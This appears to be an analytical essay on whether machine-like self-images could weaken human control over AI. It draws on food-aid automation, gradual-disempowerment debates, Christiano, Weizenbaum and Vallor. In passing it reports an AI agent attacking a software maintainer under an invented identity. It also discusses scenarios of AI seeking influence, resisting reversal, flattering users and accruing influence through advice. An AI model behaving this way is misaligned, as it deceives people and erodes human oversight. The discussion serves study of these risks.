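# Could seeing ourselves as machines weaken human control over AI?

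## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce human control over society in several ways, and one proposed way starts with how people see themselves. Some writers fear that people who describe themselves in terms meant for machines will stop valuing human judgement, and will then let the rules that hold AI to account weaken. Parts of this fear appear in the work of the philosopher Shannon Vallor and in a papal encyclical. The claim is as much about culture and politics as about technology, and it has several steps, any of which could be false.

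Suppose a county office has software that reads each food aid application in seconds, and the director has to decide whether to keep the caseworkers who used to read them. Over the years, both staff and claimants have come to describe their own judgement as slow, error-prone processing. When the director proposes to let the caseworkers go, the only qualities anyone can think to compare are speed and accuracy, and the software is better at both. A year later, a family loses its food aid by mistake and can find no one with the authority to explain the decision or reverse it.

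The office is invented, but Michigan has taken a step toward it. The state's health department now uses an AI tool to check cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-aid scheme, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Michigan has kept its caseworkers, and officials say the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Their motive for using the tool is financial. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a new federal law will make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. A state with a high error rate therefore has reason to buy error-checking software, whether or not its officials see people as machines.

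Self-understanding here means people's shared ideas about what a human being is and what matters about one. Most research on AI and the self uses a more private notion. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, uses the word for a person's interpretation of the facts about their own life, and *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, treats the self as an individual's concept of who they are. For the benefits office, one caseworker's private self-image matters less than what everybody there takes for granted about people. Private self-understanding can still affect policy, as in Osler's example of a government that urges citizens to count their steps and calories. Osler argues that once people see health as a set of personal numbers, there is less pressure to deal with its social and economic causes, but does not measure the size of this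 effect.

Machine categories are terms made for machines and applied to people, such as processing, output, optimisation and performance on tasks. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes the newest variety, the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, trained to predict text). Fluent language used to be good evidence of a human mind. Now that machines produce it too, people may reason backwards and conclude that humans must think as the machines do, and words like "training data" and "hallucination" are already available for describing memory and error. Capraro grants that people do predict, imitate and recombine. The bias is to treat this partial likeness as a whole account of the mind. So using a machine category is not a mistake in itself, since caseworkers, for example, do make errors that someone can count.

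Accountability exists where people can identify someone who must explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. This is close to the standard academic definition, which Bovens sets out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no one in particular has to examine it. In *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Kun applies the same test to AI and concludes that too many current systems fail it.

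An older system in Michigan shows how human review of a machine's decisions can remain in place but stop working. From 2013 the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. It accused more than 40,000 people in two years. The state auditor reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud. Claimants could appeal to a judge, but nobody could explain how the software had reached its findings. The law professor Michele Gilman told States Newsroom that this made the human review meaningless.

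### The four links

The worry is a chain of four claims:

1. AI changes self-understanding, so that people come to see human beings through machine categories.
2. The change weakens certain values, above all respect for human judgement and the wish to have a person answer for decisions.
3. Weaker values weaken institutions, because offices, courts and legislatures stop maintaining the posts and rules that rest on those values.
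4. Weaker institutions leave AI unaccountable and people without influence.

An experiment could support the claim about self-understanding by giving a random half of its participants long contact with chatbots and finding that they then describe human thought as prediction or output more than the other half do. Capraro proposes roughly this, and says there is no direct evidence yet on how common the belief is or what effects it has. Participants would also have to mean what they say, since a caseworker who says "I'm still processing that" may not believe that she thinks like a machine. It would count against the link if contact with AI led people to stress feeling, conscience or the body instead, or if the vocabulary came from somewhere else. Some of the machine-like language used about benefits caseworkers, for example, seems to have older sources. In Route Fifty's *Visibility into worker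 performance is key* (2026), John Maynard, a consultant at the software vendor SAS, urges states to trace error rates to individual caseworkers and so "take that human's performance to new levels". He draws on W. Edwards Deming and Peter Drucker, who taught managers to think about quality and output decades before chatbots were available.

A test of whether such talk weakens values has to hold performance constant. A claimant who prefers quick software to a slow caseworker may respect human judgement as much as ever and simply need the money sooner. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, come close to such a test. They asked 739 people in the UK, nearly half of them claimants, who should decide claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the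 program was no faster and no less accurate than the public servant, the average answer was 45.4. That is a small preference for a human decision, and neither speed nor accuracy can explain it. The answers date from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a useful baseline. But the survey did not ask how respondents see human beings. If a survey added that question, a smaller preference among people who see the mind as machine-like would support the link, while a preference of the same size would count against it.

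The best evidence that fading values weaken institutions would show that the values faded first and that this motivated the change. Suppose two offices face the same budget cut, and only the one where respect for judgement had already faded drops its human reviewers. That would be good evidence, and it would be stronger if the managers gave that loss of respect as their reason. Evidence against the link would include institutions that decay while the values stay strong, or that survive after the values fade. The second is a real possibility in the United States, because federal rules that reserve benefits decisions for civil servants apply even in an office whose staff have stopped believing in them. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these rules were meant to keep procedure fair and politics out.

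Ho and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the whole worry. They report that in 2023 state agencies made nearly half of all food-aid denials improperly or without adequate notice. They argue that due process requires agencies to measure whether a person or a machine is more likely to deprive someone of benefits wrongly. Here a machine category, the error rate, protects the claimant. The danger lies in which errors are counted. The federal error rate that states now fear leaves out eligible people whom an office wrongly turned away, so a state could improve its rate while more families went hungry.

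The last link joins two outcomes of very different size. Investigators can look for one of them, unaccountable AI, case by case, by asking whether anyone fits Bovens's description. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) developed 20 such questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions that defeat accountability. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity attacked a software project's maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent. The study is interpretive and covers a single system, but it shows that AI can escape accountability without any prior change in how people see themselves. Institutions that recover would be evidence against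 the link. MiDAS is a partial example, since lawsuits eventually won repayments and damages for many of the people it accused.

"People without influence" describes a much greater loss than a benefits office with no one to complain to. It is the end state of the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation.

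### Three other worries

Caseworkers who stop deciding cases will forget how to decide them, even in an office where everyone reveres human judgement. Practice would remedy this, but it would not reverse a change in how people see themselves. The public does mind the prospect of lost expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. On a scale of 1 to 7, the sense of having lost control averaged 5.43 among those who read that AI would erode the state's own human capacity, and 4.14 among those who read about an all-human service. The study measured how people feel about lost expertise. It did not measure how much expertise offices actually lose.

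People can also depend on AI for convenience without seeing themselves as machines. A claimant who lets a chatbot fill in a form to save an evening hasn't adopted a theory of human nature. In the same experiment, a description that mentioned only the benefits of AI raised both trust in government and the sense of lost control. People can welcome a service and still notice the loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI has already weakened their values.

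Capraro treats the belief that chatbots have feelings as the reverse error, because it credits machines with too much mind, whereas the worry here is that people credit humans with too little. People can make one error without the other. For example, the staff of the imagined office could regard their software as a mindless calculator and themselves as worse calculators.

### A strong version and a weak one

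In the strong version of the worry, a change in how people see themselves is a main cause of lost control. The office lets its caseworkers go because nobody there believes in human judgement any more, and it would have done so even with a healthy budget. In the weak version, the change removes a source of resistance to other causes. The office lets its caseworkers go because of budget pressure, as in Michigan, and nobody makes the protest that would once have stopped the director.

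The weak version assumes that there is some resistance to remove, and there is. When Wuttke and colleagues described a risk of government AI alongside its benefits, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. This doesn't show that their resistance rests on a view of what a person is, since they may simply have disliked being subject to a decision they could not appeal.

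The strong version of the worry requires all four links to hold, so it can be unlikely even if each link is more likely than not. If the links are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. Even at 80% each, the chance is only about 41%.

That multiplication is exact if each 50% is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have. But people usually judge each link by itself, and then the result depends heavily on whether the links are independent. If the claim about self-understanding has a 50% chance, and each later link has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. The total can never exceed the chance of the least likely link.

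There are reasons to expect some dependence between the links. Once the caseworkers have gone, claimants meet fewer people exercising judgement and see less to contradict the idea that judgement is processing, so the last link strengthens the first. Nguyen and colleagues found eight such relations among the conditions they studied (for example, commercial secrecy produces opacity), but all eight fall within the last link and apply to the earlier ones only by analogy. The last link can also weaken the first, since a scandal on the scale of MiDAS may teach the public to value human judgement again.

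The links in the chain could also share a cause. If budget pressure led managers both to describe staff as processors and to dismiss them, then machine talk, reduced respect, weakened offices and unaccountable software would all appear together, even though self-image had caused none of it. Correlation between the links therefore raises the odds of the bad outcome without raising the odds that the strong version explains it.

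The weak version avoids most of these problems because it assumes less. Cost and competition can weaken institutions and free AI from accountability by themselves, and self-image has to matter at only one point. Suppose that, of 100 offices under budget pressure, 40 would drop human review despite public objection and 50 would drop it if nobody objected. A change in self-image that silenced the objectors would account for ten offices. For that to happen, AI must have changed how people understand themselves, the change must have weakened the relevant values, and objection must have been able to stop an office in the first place. If each condition has an even chance, the probability of all three is 12.5%, double the figure for the full chain. But self-image would then explain only ten offices, whereas under the strong version it would explain most of the fifty. The weak version also fails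 if public objection never stops a director who is under budget pressure, or if people object only to error and delay, which better software could cure.

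## How could people lose control of society gradually, and where would self-image enter?

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover, in which an AI system outwits the people in charge and seizes power. In the account that Kulveit and colleagues give, nobody seizes anything. Firms, offices and governments hand work to AI one task at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. The argument has six claims:

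1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
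4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

A system is "aligned", in this vocabulary, when it broadly produces what people want. Alignment is explicit when people steer the system on purpose and implicit when it comes from the system's need for them. The implicit kind is easy to overlook. While the imagined benefits office still had caseworkers, it depended on people who lived in the county, had cousins on food aid and could refuse an absurd instruction or take it to a newspaper. They had that influence because the office couldn't run without them, not because any law gave it to them.

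The mechanism is simplest in the economy. Firms pay people because they need their work, and people spend the money on what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff loses customers to one that doesn't. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people will still own the machines and collect the profits, and that governments can tax whatever AI earns. He expects power to concentrate in a few human hands rather than everybody losing it. Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation depend on a state willing to enforce them. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that people who lose their savings may starve if they don't have wages to live on. Whether a few owners hold the power or nobody does may matter little to a family trying to get its food aid back.

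States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and with automated police, fewer people could refuse an order. No society has yet done without human labour, so the evidence is indirect. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which depends less on taxpayers because it has income from oil or a similar source. The comparison is imperfect because such states still need soldiers and clerks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so less dependence on taxpayers does not by itself determine whether citizens lose control.

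### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of variants (beliefs, stories, habits, fashions) that people copy, alter and drop. Until recently, every variant needed human hosts to remember it and pass it on, which loosely limited how harmful an idea could be. An idea that destroyed its hosts faster than it won new ones tended to die with them, though a belief could ruin many lives and still spread. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had to rely on converts and adopted children, and have dwindled to a handful.

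AI loosens this limit in two ways. Software can now write, recommend and repeat ideas with little human help, so an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. And once machines do the work, a group whose beliefs make its members idle or helpless no longer falls behind its neighbours. Davidson rejects much of the argument but accepts this part, and finds unconstrained cultural change "more scary" as a result.

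AI could make the problem worse by producing new kinds of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. Societies slowly develop what Kulveit and colleagues call "cultural antibodies", the habits and rules that protect people from harmful ideas, but usually only after exposure to those ideas. Most adults, for example, have learned to discount advertising. But people can also use AI to build defences, as they already do with spam filters, and nobody knows whether the persuasion or the defences would develop faster.

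The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share of influence, though they may live longer and enjoy better films. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the condition of cattle on an industrial farm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. For example, a county that has dismissed its caseworkers has not permanently lost influence if it could still hire and train new ones.

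Davidson's main objection about culture is that people with money will decide what sells, even though AI may produce most of what people read and watch. He also argues that others will see that those whom AI exploits do badly, and will copy the people who flourish. Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. As evidence, he cited anonymous social media accounts that often influence right-wing political talk in the United States, though they are run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money. This example shows that influence doesn't require wealth, but not that it can override what people want most, such as staying alive.

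A commenter on the same post argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, a critic of its privileges, partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. With capable AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if groups on the side of human control paid for only 1% of the content, theirs could be about as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer it. This is a fair reason to doubt that the side with the most content would win, but it assumes that people still like hearing that their own participation matters.

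### How losses spread

If a country tries to protect human jobs by law, the firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend. Cultural change can also influence the law, since voters who no longer mind automated decisions elect legislators who permit more of them.

Competition can also spread a change from individuals to institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes teams of humans and AI whose work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed. If those teams are also faster or better, they win contracts, and more of the economy's important work comes to reflect the altered values, even if nobody votes for the change or notices it.

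Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out fairly good, wouldn't keep one another good. Voters could protect wages, and wage earners could pay for a culture that suits them. Feedback between systems amplifies a change but doesn't determine its direction, so the argument needs an initial cause. Davidson eventually granted that ordinary economic competition could be one, because it could turn culture in favour of handing over control even while people remain rich.

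*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control starts in culture, where people form the values with which they govern the economy and the state. On this view, bad culture leads to bad politics, then to bad regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. This comes closest to the worry about self-image, because it puts values first. But the paper's evidence is much weaker than its claim. It cites only one work, from 2014, to support its statement that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on culture going first, since any of the three systems could be the first to slip from human control.

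### Where self-image could enter

Kulveit and colleagues do not name changed self-understanding as a mechanism, and their account does not require anyone to think of people as machines. Even a manager who reveres human judgement would have reason to automate if a competitor were cheaper. Self-image could still enter their account in two places.

Seeing ourselves as machines could contribute to a gradual loss of control by leading people to value human participation less. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk". An official who thinks of human judgement as slow, error-prone processing would reach that view more easily. But people can also reach it without any theory of human nature. Davidson thinks it would be reasonable once AI is much more competent than humans, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting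 a ten-year-old make big decisions. Davidson bases this on competence and takes no view on whether minds are machines.

In reply to Davidson, one of the paper's authors said that mutual reinforcement is most worrying when the ideas that win favour giving AI as much power as possible, quickly. Davidson's own attempt at the strongest version of the argument shows how that might happen. People deploy AI because it is profitable, then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that AI's goals deserve resources too, or that nobody need care what happens in twenty years. Those beliefs then silence critics. A mechanical view of people could serve the same purpose, as in the weak version of the worry, by removing resistance to a change that money had started. However, Davidson's examples all raise the standing of AI or discount the future, and none lowers the standing of human beings.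 Davidson also doubts that culture would change so far, because big changes often wait for an older generation to die and people may soon live much longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

Self-image could also enter through the way alignment is measured. If a system is aligned when it gives people what they want, and culture shapes what they want, then people could come to want less control and the system would still count as aligned. Suppose 80 of every 100 claimants want a person to decide their case, and all 80 get one. Ten years later only 20 want a person, and all 20 get one. The office has satisfied every claimant both times, but the number of human decisions has fallen by three quarters.

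This gap matters because, if the worry about self-image is right, what people want will change, and a satisfaction survey could miss that change completely. The gap doesn't defeat the larger argument, since the sixth claim describes disempowerment as an inability to command resources or influence outcomes, and an observer could check that without asking anyone what they want. The fall from 80 to 20 also doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, because the claimants may have learned that the software makes fewer mistakes.

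*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and acknowledges that any score depends on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. That would suit a claimant who cares only about getting the right amount of food aid on time. But what people care about can change. If they stop caring whether a person is accountable for the decision, we again have to judge whether that form of influence matters.

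### A threshold model

A small model with invented numbers shows why these causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose an office keeps human review for as long as the value people put on it exceeds its extra cost compared with software, both measured in dollars per case.

| Situation | Value of human review | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | Review stays |
| People value it less | 20 | 30 | Review goes |
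| Software gets cheaper | 40 | 50 | Review goes |
| A little of both | 34 | 36 | Review goes |

An outsider who sees only that the office has dropped human review cannot tell whether values fell or the cost gap grew. To find out, someone has to measure both before and after the change. In the last row, neither change would have been enough alone, since the new value of 34 still exceeds the original cost of 30, and the original value of 40 still exceeds the new cost of 36. The loss required both changes, so there is no good answer to which one caused it.

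Values can also affect when an office drops human review without affecting whether it does. If the extra cost of human review starts at 30 and rises by 2 a year, an office whose public values review at 40 drops it after five years, and one whose public values it at 34 drops it after two. A change in self-image that lowered the value from 40 to 34 would therefore end human review three years earlier. That could matter a great deal if legislators would have used those years to pass a law, but otherwise hardly at all.

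Even a measured fall in value would not show that self-image played a part, since the software may have become more accurate. Only a preference that remains when performance is equal, like the one Dong and colleagues found, could reflect a view of what human beings are.

The model also treats value and cost as separate, which they may not be. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a possible future in which AI matches people at most intellectual work and human deliberation comes to look like a cost because algorithms are faster. Each time an institution bypasses its people, they lose some of their ability to exercise judgement. In the model's terms, dropping review in some cases raises its cost and lowers its value in the rest, and both changes move the office towards the threshold. Sahoo does not measure how fast this would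 happen. In that account, using AI causes the low opinion of human deliberation, so the process can start without an earlier change in self-image.

### Two related accounts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, anticipated much of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, and machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale. It will therefore do more for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than for goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People can correct faulty measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to do so without more machine learning. The federal error rate for food aid is a small current example of a measure that can improve while its purpose suffers.

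Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for some time. A state that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people could not undo the changes because by then AI systems would be doing almost everything and could stop anyone who tried.

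The 2019 essay also describes a more violent failure, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves and eventually stop cooperating. Christiano presents both failures as results of not making AI try to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if developers succeed at that in the ordinary sense. Neither account requires people's self-image to change. Machine categories such as output and speed do suit a world that rewards what is easy to measure. But an office may measure only output and speed while everyone in it still believes that judgement matters more.

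Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, which people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh's example scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each weakens society's ability to withstand the others, and the scenario ends in collapse.

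Accumulative harms leave people visibly worse off, which gives them a reason to object before the collapse. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit describes it, could happen while people remain comfortable. Attachment to human participation may then be their only reason left to object, so a change in self-image would do more damage than in the accumulative account.

### Would people notice and stop it?

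Davidson doubts that any of this could happen slowly without people responding, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and only a few governments and companies would need to agree. These would also meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its users want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its users want.

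One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and that no division is obviously right. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Once some leaders accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same in order to keep up.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo answers that they could keep all of these abilities and still lose the power that used to come with them. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had a real say in those taxes and could spend the money, but now the office only bears his title. A commenter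 objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after both had fought Parliament for control. If that comparison is right, people would notice a transfer of power because somebody would be fighting over it.

Jedlička (2026) makes this objection most thoroughly in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger grow but leave out feedback that would check it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and they do so differently in the United States, Europe and China. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also draws on reactance theory, the finding in psychology that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it. On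 that theory, pressure to treat people as machines might make them insist that they are more than machines.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects some people to side with AI because their jobs depend on it, and grants that people could gradually lose control for a long time before unrest broke out. So his argument counts heavily against a smooth and universal decline in human influence, but less against an uneven one with conflict along the way.

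Davidson's other objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people. Leaders could ask a truthful and very intelligent assistant whether their policies were about to make them lose control, and they would have good reason to listen. One of Kulveit's co-authors accepted that such advice might be enough, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, which may not be what the person nominally in charge wants. Davidson can also imagine companies selling flattering AI because customers prefer it, though the AI would still have to be truthful when users could check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other questions.

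Advice can shift power even when it is good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses a system that can only talk. The system gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how soon that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, yet miss the influence that builds up over thousands of answers. Self-image could matter here because a user who thinks of her own judgement as a slower version of the system's has less reason to second-guess the system than one who thinks she brings something it lacks. An experiment could test whether people who see themselves as machines defer sooner.

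## What do humanist critics say is lost when people see themselves as machines?

Suppose again that claimants who once wanted a person to decide their cases no longer care whether one does, and that software gives them all what they want. Three humanist critics of AI would say that these claimants have still lost something. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who died in 2008, would have called it judgement. For Shannon Vallor it is the sense of being more than the tasks one completes, and for Pope Leo XIV it is a dignity that does not depend on results. All three also expect the loss to give somebody else more power. That claim is the hardest to support, and each of them argues for it differently.

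### Judgement and calculation

In 1966 Weizenbaum, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created ELIZA, which The Guardian (2023) calls the first chatbot. ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Users typed on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe, and the program picked out key words and turned the users' sentences into replies. When one user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA repeated the sentence with the pronouns changed.

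Three reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum, according to lecture slides in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. People wanted to talk to the program in private, some believed it had solved the problem of understanding language, and therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy. The response moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985).

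In two of these reactions, people credit a machine with too much mind, which is the opposite of the error that worries people here. Only the therapists' suggestion implies a lower view of human beings, because anyone who thinks so simple a program could treat patients must believe that a therapist does little more than the program does. These reactions are thin evidence that machines change how people understand themselves. They come from a few people meeting a novelty, and the therapists may have had a low opinion of therapy before ELIZA.

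Weizenbaum found a more explicit machine view among his colleagues. A year before the book appeared, he attacked Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, for holding such a view (Weizenbaum, 1975). Simon had written that an ant is quite a simple system, that its path looks complicated mainly because the ground is complicated, and that the same is true of human beings. Weizenbaum objected that scientists simplify reality on purpose and then accept the simplification as a complete account. Capraro objects to LLMorphism for much the same reason.

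The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. In the summary that Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in things like emotion that nobody can calculate. A caseworker who checks a claimant's income against a limit is deciding. One who considers whether to excuse a claimant for missing a deadline in the week her father died is judging. Weizenbaum's argument then runs roughly as follows:

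1. Some work, such as that of a judge or a psychiatrist, calls for judgement as well as calculation.
2. Human judgement grows out of a human life. A computer learns about the world in another way, so its intelligence will remain alien to some human affairs, however powerful it becomes.
3. If people give such work to computers anyway, they will come to see the work as calculation and themselves as objects of it.
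4. People who see themselves that way will let technical reasoning settle moral questions, and will hand over more of their own power to decide.
5. So people should not give this work to computers, even to computers that do it well.

The fourth claim moves from self-image to power. In a rereading of the book, Sarasin (2022) points out that ELIZA could do only what Weizenbaum had programmed it to do. On this reading, any power the computer has is power that human reason has given up to its own disadvantage.

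Weizenbaum's best illustration comes from the Vietnam War. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises how some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing did not feel that opposing it on moral grounds was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum called this the "imperialism of instrumental reason", in which arguments about means displace arguments about whether the end is right. The story gives some support to the claim that people in an institution can still hold values that no longer influence what it does. But it doesn't show that the scientists thought of themselves as machines, since they may simply have known what generals would listen to.

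Weizenbaum's most concrete warning about power concerns surveillance. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) repeats his book's prediction that governments and other large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping. It cites a newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telex messages. This warning doesn't involve self-image, because an agency can spy on citizens even if they have a very high opinion of human beings.

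McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name, had written a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. Part of the review was political, and in his reply Weizenbaum complained repeatedly that McCarthy traced his views to the "new left". McCarthy's better objections were about therapy and authority. He saw nothing wrong with a machine giving psychotherapy if it cured people. He also pointed out that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. Weizenbaum still has to explain why a task can be fine for a person but wrong for a machine that gets the same result.

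He explained that a cure can do too much harm to be worthwhile, as prefrontal lobotomy did when it "cured" some mental disorders. He feared that machine therapy would encourage patients to regard themselves as mere objects and give the wider culture a damaging image of what it means to be human. He compared this to surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, especially themselves.

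The lobotomy comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor could find a lobotomy's harm by examining the patient, while the harm Weizenbaum feared from machine therapy would be spread across a whole culture and appear in nobody's medical record. He offered no evidence that it would happen, and the remark about surgeons is an impression. Still, McCarthy's test measures only whether patients get better, so even a large harm to how everyone else sees human beings could never count against the machine.

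McCarthy also found menacing Weizenbaum's remark that people who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do". He thought someone would have to apply the remark to particular cases, and that priests gather quickly around any such source of power. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the opposite, since people need no experts to tell them right from wrong. That may be a good answer about private conscience, but it doesn't help anyone apply a list of tasks that computers must not do. A legislature or court would have to rule on whether sorting food-aid claims is judging or merely deciding, and whoever made the ruling would gain power over everyone who wanted a faster answer.

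The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that evidence should play a significant part in judging computers' decisions about human welfare. Ho and colleagues now take a similar approach to benefits decisions. Weizenbaum would not have accepted such evidence as decisive. *Judging Computation* quotes his view that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but "ought not be given such tasks".

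This makes Weizenbaum's argument unusually hard for progress in AI to refute. When McCarthy read him as denying that computers could reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum replied by quoting his own book, which says he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. His premise that a computer's intelligence would be alien to people has since become the hardest to defend. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, including accounts of grief, illness and forgiveness. A model has never lost a father, but "alien" is a strong word for a system trained on so many accounts of that loss. It is less obvious than it was in 1976 that lacking the experience disqualifies a computer from excusing a missed deadline.

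Sandvig (2015), in *What I'm Reading This Week*, described Weizenbaum's debate about computer psychotherapists as one that had passed. Seven years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the same chatbot format as Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* goes back to ELIZA to explain that choice, and suggests that the format probably attracted the developers because it let them create personas.

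### The human being as a performer of tasks

In September 2023, at a machine learning conference, Vallor asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio why people kept calling AI "superhuman". How could a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence become more than human just by solving problems faster? Bengio interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and then why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Noema*, tells this story and builds an argument on it:

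1. Bengio calls an AI system superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks".
2. But the word means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and hopes as people do, only more intensely. A forklift can lift more than a person and nobody calls it superhuman.
3. Calling a task machine superhuman therefore implies that a human being is a task machine too, and a slower one.
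4. As this way of talking spreads, people come to see themselves like that.
5. People who do so stop defending the standards, such as dignity and autonomy, that have protected them from those who value only their output.
6. So the word helps to deprive people of agency, whatever AI itself can or can't do.

Vallor thinks computational theories of mind are mistaken or incomplete, but her objection doesn't depend on this, and she allows that they could be right about how brains work at the most basic level. She was disturbed that Bengio refused, at least at first, to agree that human intelligence includes a good deal that current AI lacks. The account of the exchange is hers alone. She also reports that Bengio was more conciliatory when he later returned to her question, and says she isn't sure he really holds the view she heard.

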